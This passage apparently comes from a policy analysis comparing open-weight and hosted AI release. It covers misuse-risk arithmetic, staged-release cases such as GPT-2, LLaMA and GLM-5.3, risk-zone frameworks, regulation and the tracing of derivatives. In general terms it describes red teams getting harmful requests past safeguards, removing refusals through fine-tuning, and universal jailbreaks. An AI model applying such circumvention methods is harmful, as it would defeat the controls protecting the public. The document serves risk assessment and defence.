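In this simple version, only *a* differs between hosted and open release. For a downloaded model, *a* depends on hardware, skill and the supply of derivatives. For a hosted model, it depends on how well identity checks, filters and bans work. The analyst should measure *u* against the best tools the attackers already have. For example, if the model raises low-skilled attackers' success rate from 0.2% to 0.3%, their *u* is 0.001.

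### The same attackers under two forms of release

| Group | N | u | N × u | a, open | a, hosted | Attacks, open | Attacks, hosted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled attackers | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Skilled teams | 50 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Well-resourced groups | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
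| Total | | | 2.25 | | | 1.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The unrestricted-access assumption sets every *a* to 1, which gives a ceiling of 2.25 extra attacks a year. Practical barriers lower the total for open release to 1.45, mainly because most low-skilled attackers never get the model running. Hosting the model with working controls gives 0.50, so publishing the weights adds 0.95 attacks a year compared with hosting.

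If the analyst applies the assumption to both forms of release, each total is 2.25, and publishing the weights wrongly appears to add no risk. If he applies it only to open release, the difference between the totals is 1.75, nearly twice what the estimates of real access support.

Skilled teams make fewer than 5% of the attempts but account for 0.60 of the 0.95 attacks. Skilled teams and low-skilled attackers have the same N × u, so an error of 0.1 in a changes the result by 0.1 attacks for either group. The analyst should therefore do more research on whichever group's access is less well known.

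### Changing one answer at a time

| Change | Open | Hosted | Added by open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 a year |
| Somebody hosts a derivative cheaply (low-skilled a = 0.9) | 2.05 | 0.50 | 1.55 a year |
| Hosted controls are weak (a = 0.25, 0.8, 1) | 1.45 | 1.30 | 0.15 a year |
| Both of these | 2.05 | 1.30 | 0.75 a year |
| An equivalent open model arrives in five months | 1.45 a year until then | 0.50 a year until then | About 0.40 in total |
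| An equivalent open model is already available | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

A cheaply hosted derivative is the only single change that raises the open total, and the developer can't control whether somebody offers one. Weak hosted controls nearly eliminate the difference between the open and hosted totals, mostly because skilled teams get past them. When both changes happen, the difference is 0.75, fairly close to the original figure. Testing one change at a time would miss this, so the analyst should also test changes that could plausibly occur together.

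The figure of 0.40 is the number of extra attacks in the five months before the equivalent arrives (0.95 a year × 5/12). If no equivalent ever arrived, the total would reach nearly three after three years.

Nobody knows the arrival date in advance. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, handles this by giving each group its own rate λ of finding a substitute, whether by theft, through a foreign release or by training a model on a hosted one's answers. The capability that a release adds for that group by time t is then

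q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the model is to them and e^(−λt) is the chance that they still have no substitute. With an average wait of five months, λ is 2.4 a year. The expected total is still about 0.40 attacks, but there is a 9% chance that attackers would have had to wait more than a year.

If an equivalent is already available, u is close to zero for anyone who can use it, though perhaps not exactly zero, since the new model could be easier to run or fine-tune.

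### How published models estimate access

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) give the closest published counterpart to this calculation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each of ten kinds of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then multiply the harm that AI adds by a factor for the form of release, which is 1 for an ordinary public API. Their totals are for a model about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview.

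| Form of release | Factor | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 for every attacker | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 for every attacker | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |

Open weights look twice as harmful as a public API because Anterola and colleagues chose a factor of 2. They describe all their factors as uncited priors that audits should replace. They also apply the factor of 2 to every attacker, which is hard to justify because a phishing gang and an intelligence service face very different obstacles in running a large model. Their factors for vetted access do vary by attacker, from 0.001 for the least skilled to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

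Another weakness of the dollar totals is that most of the headline figure comes from common crimes such as phishing, where AI is assumed to add 10–20% more attempts. Under the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated network attack used to measure capability would still add about $49.9 billion of harm. The breakdown is useful, but the numbers are not evidence that one form of release is twice as dangerous as another.

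In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, used survey answers to model the risk from worms, malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. They asked cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters to assume an open-weight release without safeguards, then to estimate how much two other policies would change the risk. One policy was hosted access with safeguards, and the other gave vetted defenders the model four months before everyone else.

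The median expert and the median forecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several thought safeguards would mostly stop less skilled attackers, which fits a hosted value of *a* that rises with skill. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, all before Mythos Preview came out.

Testing can give a better estimate of a. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying a red team to imitate attackers and try to get harmful requests past a hosted model's safeguards. The developer records how long each request takes and adds the time lost to account bans. It then compares the total with experts' estimates of how long real attackers would persist.

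Suppose an attack takes 100 hours with an unrestricted model and evading the safeguards takes another 200. If a quarter of the attackers willing to spend 100 hours would also spend 300, *a* is roughly 0.25. (In the full method, the chance of success rises with time, so an attacker who gives up early may still have gained something.) An analyst could similarly estimate *a* for an open-weight model by timing how long people take to set it up and remove its refusals. Measuring the obstacles to misuse in hours for both forms of release would make them much easier to compare.

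### Why the number of attempts and the uplift can change

The calculation uses the same N for both forms of release, but a capable model may attract people who would not otherwise have attempted an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes, with and without AI. Its estimates generally show more attempted attacks with AI.

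A new attacker's entire chance of success counts as added risk, because they would not have made an attempt without the model. If open release prompted 100 new low-skilled attempts a year, each with a 0.3% chance of success, it would add an expected 0.3 successful attacks a year. That is as much as the existing low-skilled attackers contribute in the original calculation.

An uplift trial can also give a misleading value for u, because it usually covers only part of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports predictions about a randomised trial of laboratory skills. Forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. By their judgement, an analyst who put the fivefold figure straight into a risk calculation would greatly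 overstate the increase. Tse and colleagues point out that u can also rise after release if somebody fine-tunes the model further.

### What a count of attacks leaves out

The formula gives every successful attack equal weight. Anterola and colleagues assume harms that range from $10,000 for a successful phishing attack to $10 billion for a compromise on a national scale. Suppose a successful attack causes $100,000 of harm if it comes from low-skilled attackers, $4 million if it comes from skilled teams and $500 million if it comes from well-resourced groups. Open release then adds about $52 million of harm a year. Well-resourced groups cause 95% of that added harm, although they account for only a tenth of the extra attacks.

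With weak hosted controls, the added harm falls to about $0.4 million, because well-resourced groups can use the hosted model as easily as the open one. A developer worried mainly about severe attacks therefore needs to know whether its controls stop the most capable attackers, even if they barely affect the number of attacks.

Monitoring can also prevent attacks that would have succeeded without AI. Fear of being identified might lead low-skilled attackers to abandon 100 of their 1,000 attempts altogether. If 0.2% of those would have succeeded without AI, the hosted total would fall from 0.50 to about 0.30. The total would not fall this way if the attackers switched to another tool instead.

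Defenders also gain from a model. In the original calculation, open release would lead to fewer attacks overall if it helped defenders prevent over 0.95 more attacks a year than hosting would. Anterola and colleagues assume no defensive gains in their main estimate, but they calculate that the total for a public API would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion if defenders offset 75% of the harm from common crimes.

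Who gains more from an open release can depend on how soon each group would have found a substitute. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find one, and defenders take about 1.43 years. If the model is equally useful to both, its release therefore adds more to the defenders' capability. But the baseline also includes opportunistic attackers, who have hardly any substitutes and so gain almost the full benefit.

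Halstead and Righetti expect models that find and exploit software flaws to increase the risk of worms for two weeks to three months after release, because AI speeds up writing fixes more than it speeds up installing them. They consider the longer-term effect ambiguous, since software makers can use the same models to remove flaws before they ship a product.

### When an average misleads

If the extra attacks happen independently, an average of 0.95 a year means a 61% chance of at least one in any given year. But the same average could come from 19 attacks in one year out of twenty and none in the others. Attacks may well cluster like this, because one software flaw can expose thousands of organisations at once.

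Hosted controls can also fail for every user at once. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone published a jailbreak that worked on every request. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, because attackers needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that fixed the problem within a month would have stayed below the limit, but no such fix is possible with an open-weight model. Clymer and colleagues call their simulation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and a faster kind of attack would leave less time for a fix.

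Averages are least useful for rare catastrophes. A worm that causes $100 billion of damage once a century has the same average annual cost as one that causes $1 billion every year, but a government would have to prepare for them differently. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the WannaCry worm cost about $1 billion in 2017 and NotPetya about $10 billion later that year. They think worse versions could have cost around $100 billion.

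For such events, the chance of exceeding a given level of harm is clearer to report. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical levels of ability. For an epidemic of exactly that size, these risks average out to 300 and 1,500 deaths a year, which could easily suggest regular small incidents.

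### Reporting a range

Reporting a single figure of 0.95 would imply far more certainty than the inputs justify. The two changes to access give a range from 0.15, with weak hosted controls, to 1.55, with a cheaply hosted derivative. If every u could also be half or twice its original value, the range widens to between about 0.08 and 3.1. The analyst could then report: "Open release would add about one successful attack a year, and plausibly between 0.1 and 3. If an equivalent open model were released in five months, the total added would be between 0.03 and 1.3."

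The range never falls below zero because every a in the example is at least as high for open release as for hosting, and because the formula leaves out what defenders gain. The result is therefore not evidence that open release always increases harm.

With more inputs, a simulation is easier than working through combinations by hand. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask experts to estimate each input and turn their uncertainty into a probability distribution. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values many times and calculates the total each time. A comparison of two forms of release should use the same N and u for both in each draw, because the attackers and the model are the same. Inputs likely to be wrong together should also vary together. If controls stop fewer low-skilled attackers than expected, they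 probably stop fewer skilled teams too, and drawing the two values independently would make the range too narrow.

The limits the analyst chooses for each input can still determine the answer. Commey compared four release policies at 2,048 combinations of inputs. Controlled access was the best policy in 7.7% of the combinations when he used narrow limits and in 32.3% when he used wide ones. He warns that these shares are not probabilities, because they depend on which combinations he chose to test.

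It also helps to ask experts for the total risk directly. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* cites older research finding that people estimate better when they consider each factor separately, but questions whether the improvement remains when the factors are combined. Halstead and Righetti used both approaches. Their factor-by-factor model implied that expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1–10 billion a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the most powerful kind of exploit. Direct estimates suggested a three- to fivefold increase in risk. The two methods gave broadly similar estimates of the risk, but the same people supplied many of the estimates for both, so both could contain the same mistakes.

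## Choosing how to release a model and what to check afterwards

In the worked example, open release would add about 0.1 to 3 successful attacks a year compared with hosting. A range that wide is rarely enough to decide what a developer should do. There are also options between publishing the weights and keeping them secret, and they differ in how much the developer can learn before taking a step it cannot undo.

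### Six options

| Option | What the developer can learn | What it can still reverse | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | What its own staff and invited testers find | Everything | Somebody steals the weights or publishes an equal, and defenders have had no chance to prepare |
| Host only | How customers use the model and try to misuse it | Access, filters and the model itself | Attackers get past the controls, or the filters block defenders |
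| Hosted fine-tuning | What people want to train the model to do | The same, and customers' modified versions | A customer trains the refusals away without the provider noticing |
| Gated download | Who applied, and what they choose to report | Future approvals only | One recipient passes the file on |
| Staged release | Whatever each stage shows | Everything until somebody outside has the weights | The stages are too short, or publication follows whatever they show |
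| Immediate publication | What outsiders publish or report | Its own download page | Any mistake is permanent |

Thinking Machines, which sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker, argues that such services give users most of the benefits of openness while the provider can still monitor use and revoke access. It accepts that customers can do more harm this way than through an ordinary API. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a trial for open release will usually not want to restrict customers' training data, because restrictions would hide the misuse the developer hopes to learn about. The developer therefore has to accept more risk to learn more from the trial.

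The risk that a gated download will leak grows with the number of people approved. If each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the file on, the chance of a leak is about 2% with 20 recipients and 63% with 1,000. Gating may prevent a leak when only a few laboratories have access under contract, but a developer that approves thousands of researchers should expect the weights to become public.

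Engineers have also looked for ways to give people only part of a model. In split deployment, some of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion, and that researchers do not yet know how this changes with larger models. The two parts must also exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Another method encrypts the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. So far it is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest open-weight models.

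### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI's GPT-2 is the best-known staged release. In February 2019 the company announced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters but published only a version less than a tenth that size, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, outside researchers studied how convincing readers found the text and how well software could detect it. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

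Each of those steps was irreversible because it put a set of weights online. OpenAI could watch what people did with the weaker versions but had to guess what they would do with the strongest. In August two computer science graduates published their own replica of the full model, estimating that the computing cost about $50,000. Holding back the full model therefore kept the capability from others for about six months at most. The absence of misuse is weak evidence that staging works, since GPT-2 could do very little by later standards.

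Meta instead tried to restrict access to LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. On 24 February 2023 it began accepting applications, and it sent the weights to researchers it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them through BitTorrent. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people could still share the files directly. By mid-March a programmer had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. Meta had a list of everyone it had approved but could not use it to get the files back. That July it published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone who accepted its licence.

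### Widening access in stages

Thinking Machines' July 2026 proposal stages access by what people can do with the model, not by the model's size. A limited group first uses the model through an API, then the public uses it under monitoring, and the company may eventually publish the weights. The company can stop or go back a stage at any point before it publishes the weights, whereas OpenAI could not withdraw a version of GPT-2 once it had published it.

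Early API access lets defenders find weaknesses and patch systems, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing did. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model into protective tools. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Vetted safety researchers get access to the model's internals. Finally, monitored public use shows the kinds of misuse to expect once the controls are gone.

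Only the public stage provides much evidence about criminals, and even that evidence is limited. Suppose a provider monitors a random sample of 3,000 accounts, would detect any misuse, and finds none. The true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or a thousand people among a million later users. Someone planning an attack also has a good reason to wait for the weights if they know the weights will be released.

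Thinking Machines would release a model in steps, choosing at each one the most open option that the evidence supports, so publication is not automatic. It would move fast enough that what defenders learn stays relevant. But it has not settled what evidence should justify the next step, what should pause the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Its own Inkling models hardly tested the plan, because people could already download models of similar or greater strength.

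Few developers report using staged deployment. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025 and six image and video models often used for deepfakes. They found no mention of it for any of the 16 models, though some developers may have done it without saying so.

### The two weeks before GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until the evening of 28 August. During those two weeks, according to Axios, the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Z.ai restricted sensitive exploit features to these partners and published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects.

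Tse and colleagues present the release of GLM-5.3 as a good example of a staged release. They say that vetted partners evaluated the model first, wider access and an API followed, and the weights came last, once the safety evaluations were complete. Z.ai co-wrote that account, which cites the company's own post of 14 August. The post could announce a plan but could not confirm that Z.ai carried it out.

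ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported on 15 August that subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could already use the model, which fits the account poorly. The partners may have had it before the announcement, or may have had exploit features that subscribers lacked. But neither Axios nor Tse and colleagues name a partner or say when one got access, so we have only Z.ai's word for the length of any head start.

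Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI is Z.ai's partner on the framework, so he is not entirely independent.

The public also knows little about what Z.ai learned from its safety testing. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation but gives no results or standard that the model had to meet. Two months after the release, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn recent Firefox fixes into working attacks. Z.ai may have known about such abilities and judged them acceptable, or two weeks may have been too short to discover them.

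IT之家 also reports that the licence demands a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. A small host that advertises uncensored models would be exempt, although it probably attracts more people with bad intentions than a large cloud company does. (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the licence is the standard MIT one, which contains no such condition. IT之家 attributes its version to a named Z.ai manager, so it is probably the better guide.)

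### Four dimensions and three zones

The framework by Tse and colleagues gives developers a rule for choosing among these options. It weighs four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment (E):** where and under what oversight people run the model.
- **Threat source (T):** who or what could cause harm with it, from criminals to careless operators.
- **Enabling capability (C):** which harmful tasks the model makes possible without added safeguards.
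- **Societal resilience (R):** how well society can withstand the harm and recover.

A model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. Tse and colleagues set the threshold lower for open weights because people can run a downloaded model anywhere and every type of attacker gets it at once. A provider that hosts its model can tolerate a more capable one because its controls reduce the risk. They add that thresholds for open models might rise if the community becomes good at finding threats.

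The result places a model in one of three zones. A green model can be released fully and openly, because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone uncensors the model or maliciously fine-tunes it. A yellow model is tolerable only with extra measures, such as staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting while the developer evaluates whether to publish the weights. A red model has crossed a red line, which the framework treats as unacceptable, so the developer suspends or postpones its release. A companion framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI defines the red lines for hacking, biology and other areas.

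Parts of the framework can be applied without numbers. A developer that has never tested a modified version of its model has no basis for calling the model green, because the definition covers modified versions. The framework also matches the amount of testing to the model's strength. A model that exceeds the best closed models gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that equals them gets standard tests, and one well below them gets lighter tests.

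The central comparison is harder to apply because E, T, C and R have no common unit, so two analysts could both follow the rule and still disagree. One could conclude from GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox that the model's abilities had outpaced society's defences. The other could reply that the attacks needed an unpublished flaw.

A developer that sets a capability limit for an open model has to state whether the limit applies to the model as released or after malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, but they state their lower threshold for open models in terms of the model as released. Suppose a hosted model may score up to 60 on a hacking test, and an open one up to 50. An open model that scores 45 as released and 55 after malicious fine-tuning passes on the first score and fails on the second.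 The lower limit already partly allows for fine-tuning, so applying it to the fine-tuned score counts some of the danger twice.

The rule can also support release in countries where hospitals patch their systems quickly and oppose it elsewhere, but a developer cannot limit published weights to particular countries.

A developer could fill the gap with a limit on extra harm. Suppose it will accept one additional successful attack a year. The model is green if the whole estimated range is below one, red if the whole range is above it, and yellow if the range includes it. The worked example is yellow because its range is 0.1 to 3. The purpose of a staged release is then to narrow the range. The developer can publish the model if monitored use and better tests narrow the range to 0.1–0.8, but should not if they narrow it to 1.2–3. The limit also settles what happens to a yellow model at the end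 of its stages, which the framework leaves unclear. The model should be green by then, because publication removes most of the measures that made its risk tolerable.

### The argument over open weights in 2026

The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, intensified the debate over open weights. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter against restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which carries the text, listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models.

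The signatories concede that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control", but they oppose a ban. They argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers already use, that many independent teams will find flaws one company would miss, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Many signatories have money at stake, including chip makers, cloud companies and Venice AI, which sells access to uncensored models. But Hugging Face's experience in July supports their point about defenders.

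Anthropic did not sign. In its reply, Dario Amodei says the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, controls on chip sales to China, and action against industrial-scale distillation of American models.

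Amodei disagrees with the letter about who benefits from wide access. In biology, he thinks a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. This is a good reason not to apply conclusions about hacking to biology, since a software company can send out a fix in days. He would use tests to determine whether open models are riskier. He does not say in his reply what should happen to a model that fails, but if nobody may publish it, mandatory testing would ban some open models without banning the whole category. Amodei also accepts that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

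Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue for tiered release, in which developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. They object that, without a common standard, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They also doubt that licences can prevent misuse, citing allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

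These positions differ most when the evidence is unclear. If a model's estimated harm straddles the limit, Özcan and colleagues would keep the weights closed until the developer had shown that it could manage the risk. Waiting for demonstrated harm, as suggested in the letter, favours publication. That approach works for products that a company can recall, but not for published weights. However, no test can rule out every misuse, so a strict enough demand for proof of safety would block useful models indefinitely.

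Signing the letter did not commit a company to supporting every release. On 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned publicly about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

### What governments require

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, test them adversarially, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks, whether or not the weights are public. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open models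 are hard to monitor after release, the Code emphasises safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

Somebody who modifies a model can become its provider under these rules if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a rough test of whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who publishes an uncensored derivative would not normally take on a provider's duties, even though the derivative may be much more dangerous than the original.

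China encourages open models while asking their publishers to take more precautions. According to The Wire China, Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference in July 2026 to encourage open source and warned about AI's advance in the same speech. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services cover open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues read them as dealing mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights.

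TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The framework is guidance, not law. According to Tse and colleagues, it asks model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. (They cite version 3.0 in their references but call it 2.0 in the text, so some of this may come from the earlier edition.) None of these measures would prevent an attacker from obtaining the weights.

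In the United States, NTIA concluded in July 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had commissioned the review and required reports from developers of advanced models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models as a way to spread American technology.

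Kimi K3 complicated that policy. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported in late July that the administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of copying American research through distillation. In mid-August, Axios reported that the administration was still considering how to regulate open models. Sanctions might discourage companies from using or hosting Chinese models and make future releases less likely, but they would not affect copies that criminals have already downloaded.

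### Tracing copies and retesting

One way a developer can try to trace its model after release is to embed a watermark beforehand, a hidden mark that identifies the model or its output. The easiest kind adds a statistical pattern as the program chooses each word, and anyone who runs the model can switch it off. Other watermarks are in the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that changes such as quantisation, fine-tuning, merging and pruning can make current ones undetectable. People routinely make these changes for other reasons, so a watermark can disappear without anybody trying to remove it.

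Heritage inference compares two models' weights to judge whether one descends from the other, so it needs no mark. Testing one pair takes little compute, but mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and existing methods struggle with merged models and with models trained on another model's answers. A developer looking only for descendants of its own model has a much easier task, but would still have to check the matches carefully. If 20 of 5,000 new uploads descended from its model, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 50 of the others.

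The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though people can evade it. The institute thinks the main obstacle is getting distribution platforms to use them. A developer could also search Hugging Face each week for versions of its own model labelled "abliterated". CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed there under that term.

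Companies that host the model can report what their customers do with it. Tse and colleagues also suggest watching for abuse of comparable hosted models and sharing early warnings between companies. If criminals start using a hosted model for a new type of fraud, others are probably trying it with downloaded models. An incident report is most useful if it states which version of the model the attacker used, whether anyone had modified it, what tools it had and how far the attack got.

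Developers should also repeat their tests, because people keep finding better ways to use the same published file. Tse and colleagues call for new tests whenever training methods, tools, agent abilities or the form of release change materially. After publication, outsiders make most of those changes.

| What has changed | What to test again | What the result can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| A cleaner way to remove refusals | A helpful-only version on dangerous tasks | Warnings to defenders, and the next release |
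| Better agent software | The same tasks with the new tools and more attempts | Which systems defenders patch first |
| Cheaper hardware or fine-tuning | The estimate of who can run and modify the model | The limit set for future models |
| A derivative trained on specialist data | The derivative itself | Requests to hosts and repositories to remove it |
| A reported attack | The steps the model helped with | Any of these decisions |

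Someone has to pay for this work, and a developer has little commercial reason to keep testing a model it has replaced. Government institutes could take over testing the most widely used of these models, since they can download the weights without permission.

### When a published model proves dangerous

The developer can stop offering the download and ask repositories and hosts to do the same. The UK AI Security Institute says this can still slow the model's spread. It probably helps most in the first days, when few people have the file.

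The institute also suggests replacing the model with a safer version to make the dangerous one obsolete sooner. Legitimate users will switch if the replacement is at least as good, but attackers will switch only if it serves them better, which could happen if it is more capable and its safeguards are just as easy to remove. The replacement therefore has to lack the dangerous ability altogether, and its developer should test it after fine-tuning before publishing it.

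Warning defenders may do more good, but a public announcement that a model can write a certain kind of exploit also shows attackers which model file to save. The developer or researcher who makes the discovery should therefore tell the people who can fix the weakness, such as software makers or DNA-synthesis companies, before publishing. This is much quicker if the developer has a list of contacts and an agreed plan before the release.

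Tse and colleagues likewise say that if a published model moves into the red zone, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. Epoch AI's work on Firefox is a small example. Epoch reported a flaw to Mozilla and published its study only after Mozilla had fixed it. Downloaded copies of GLM-5.3 still work as well as before, but attacks that use the flaw should fail against any updated browser.
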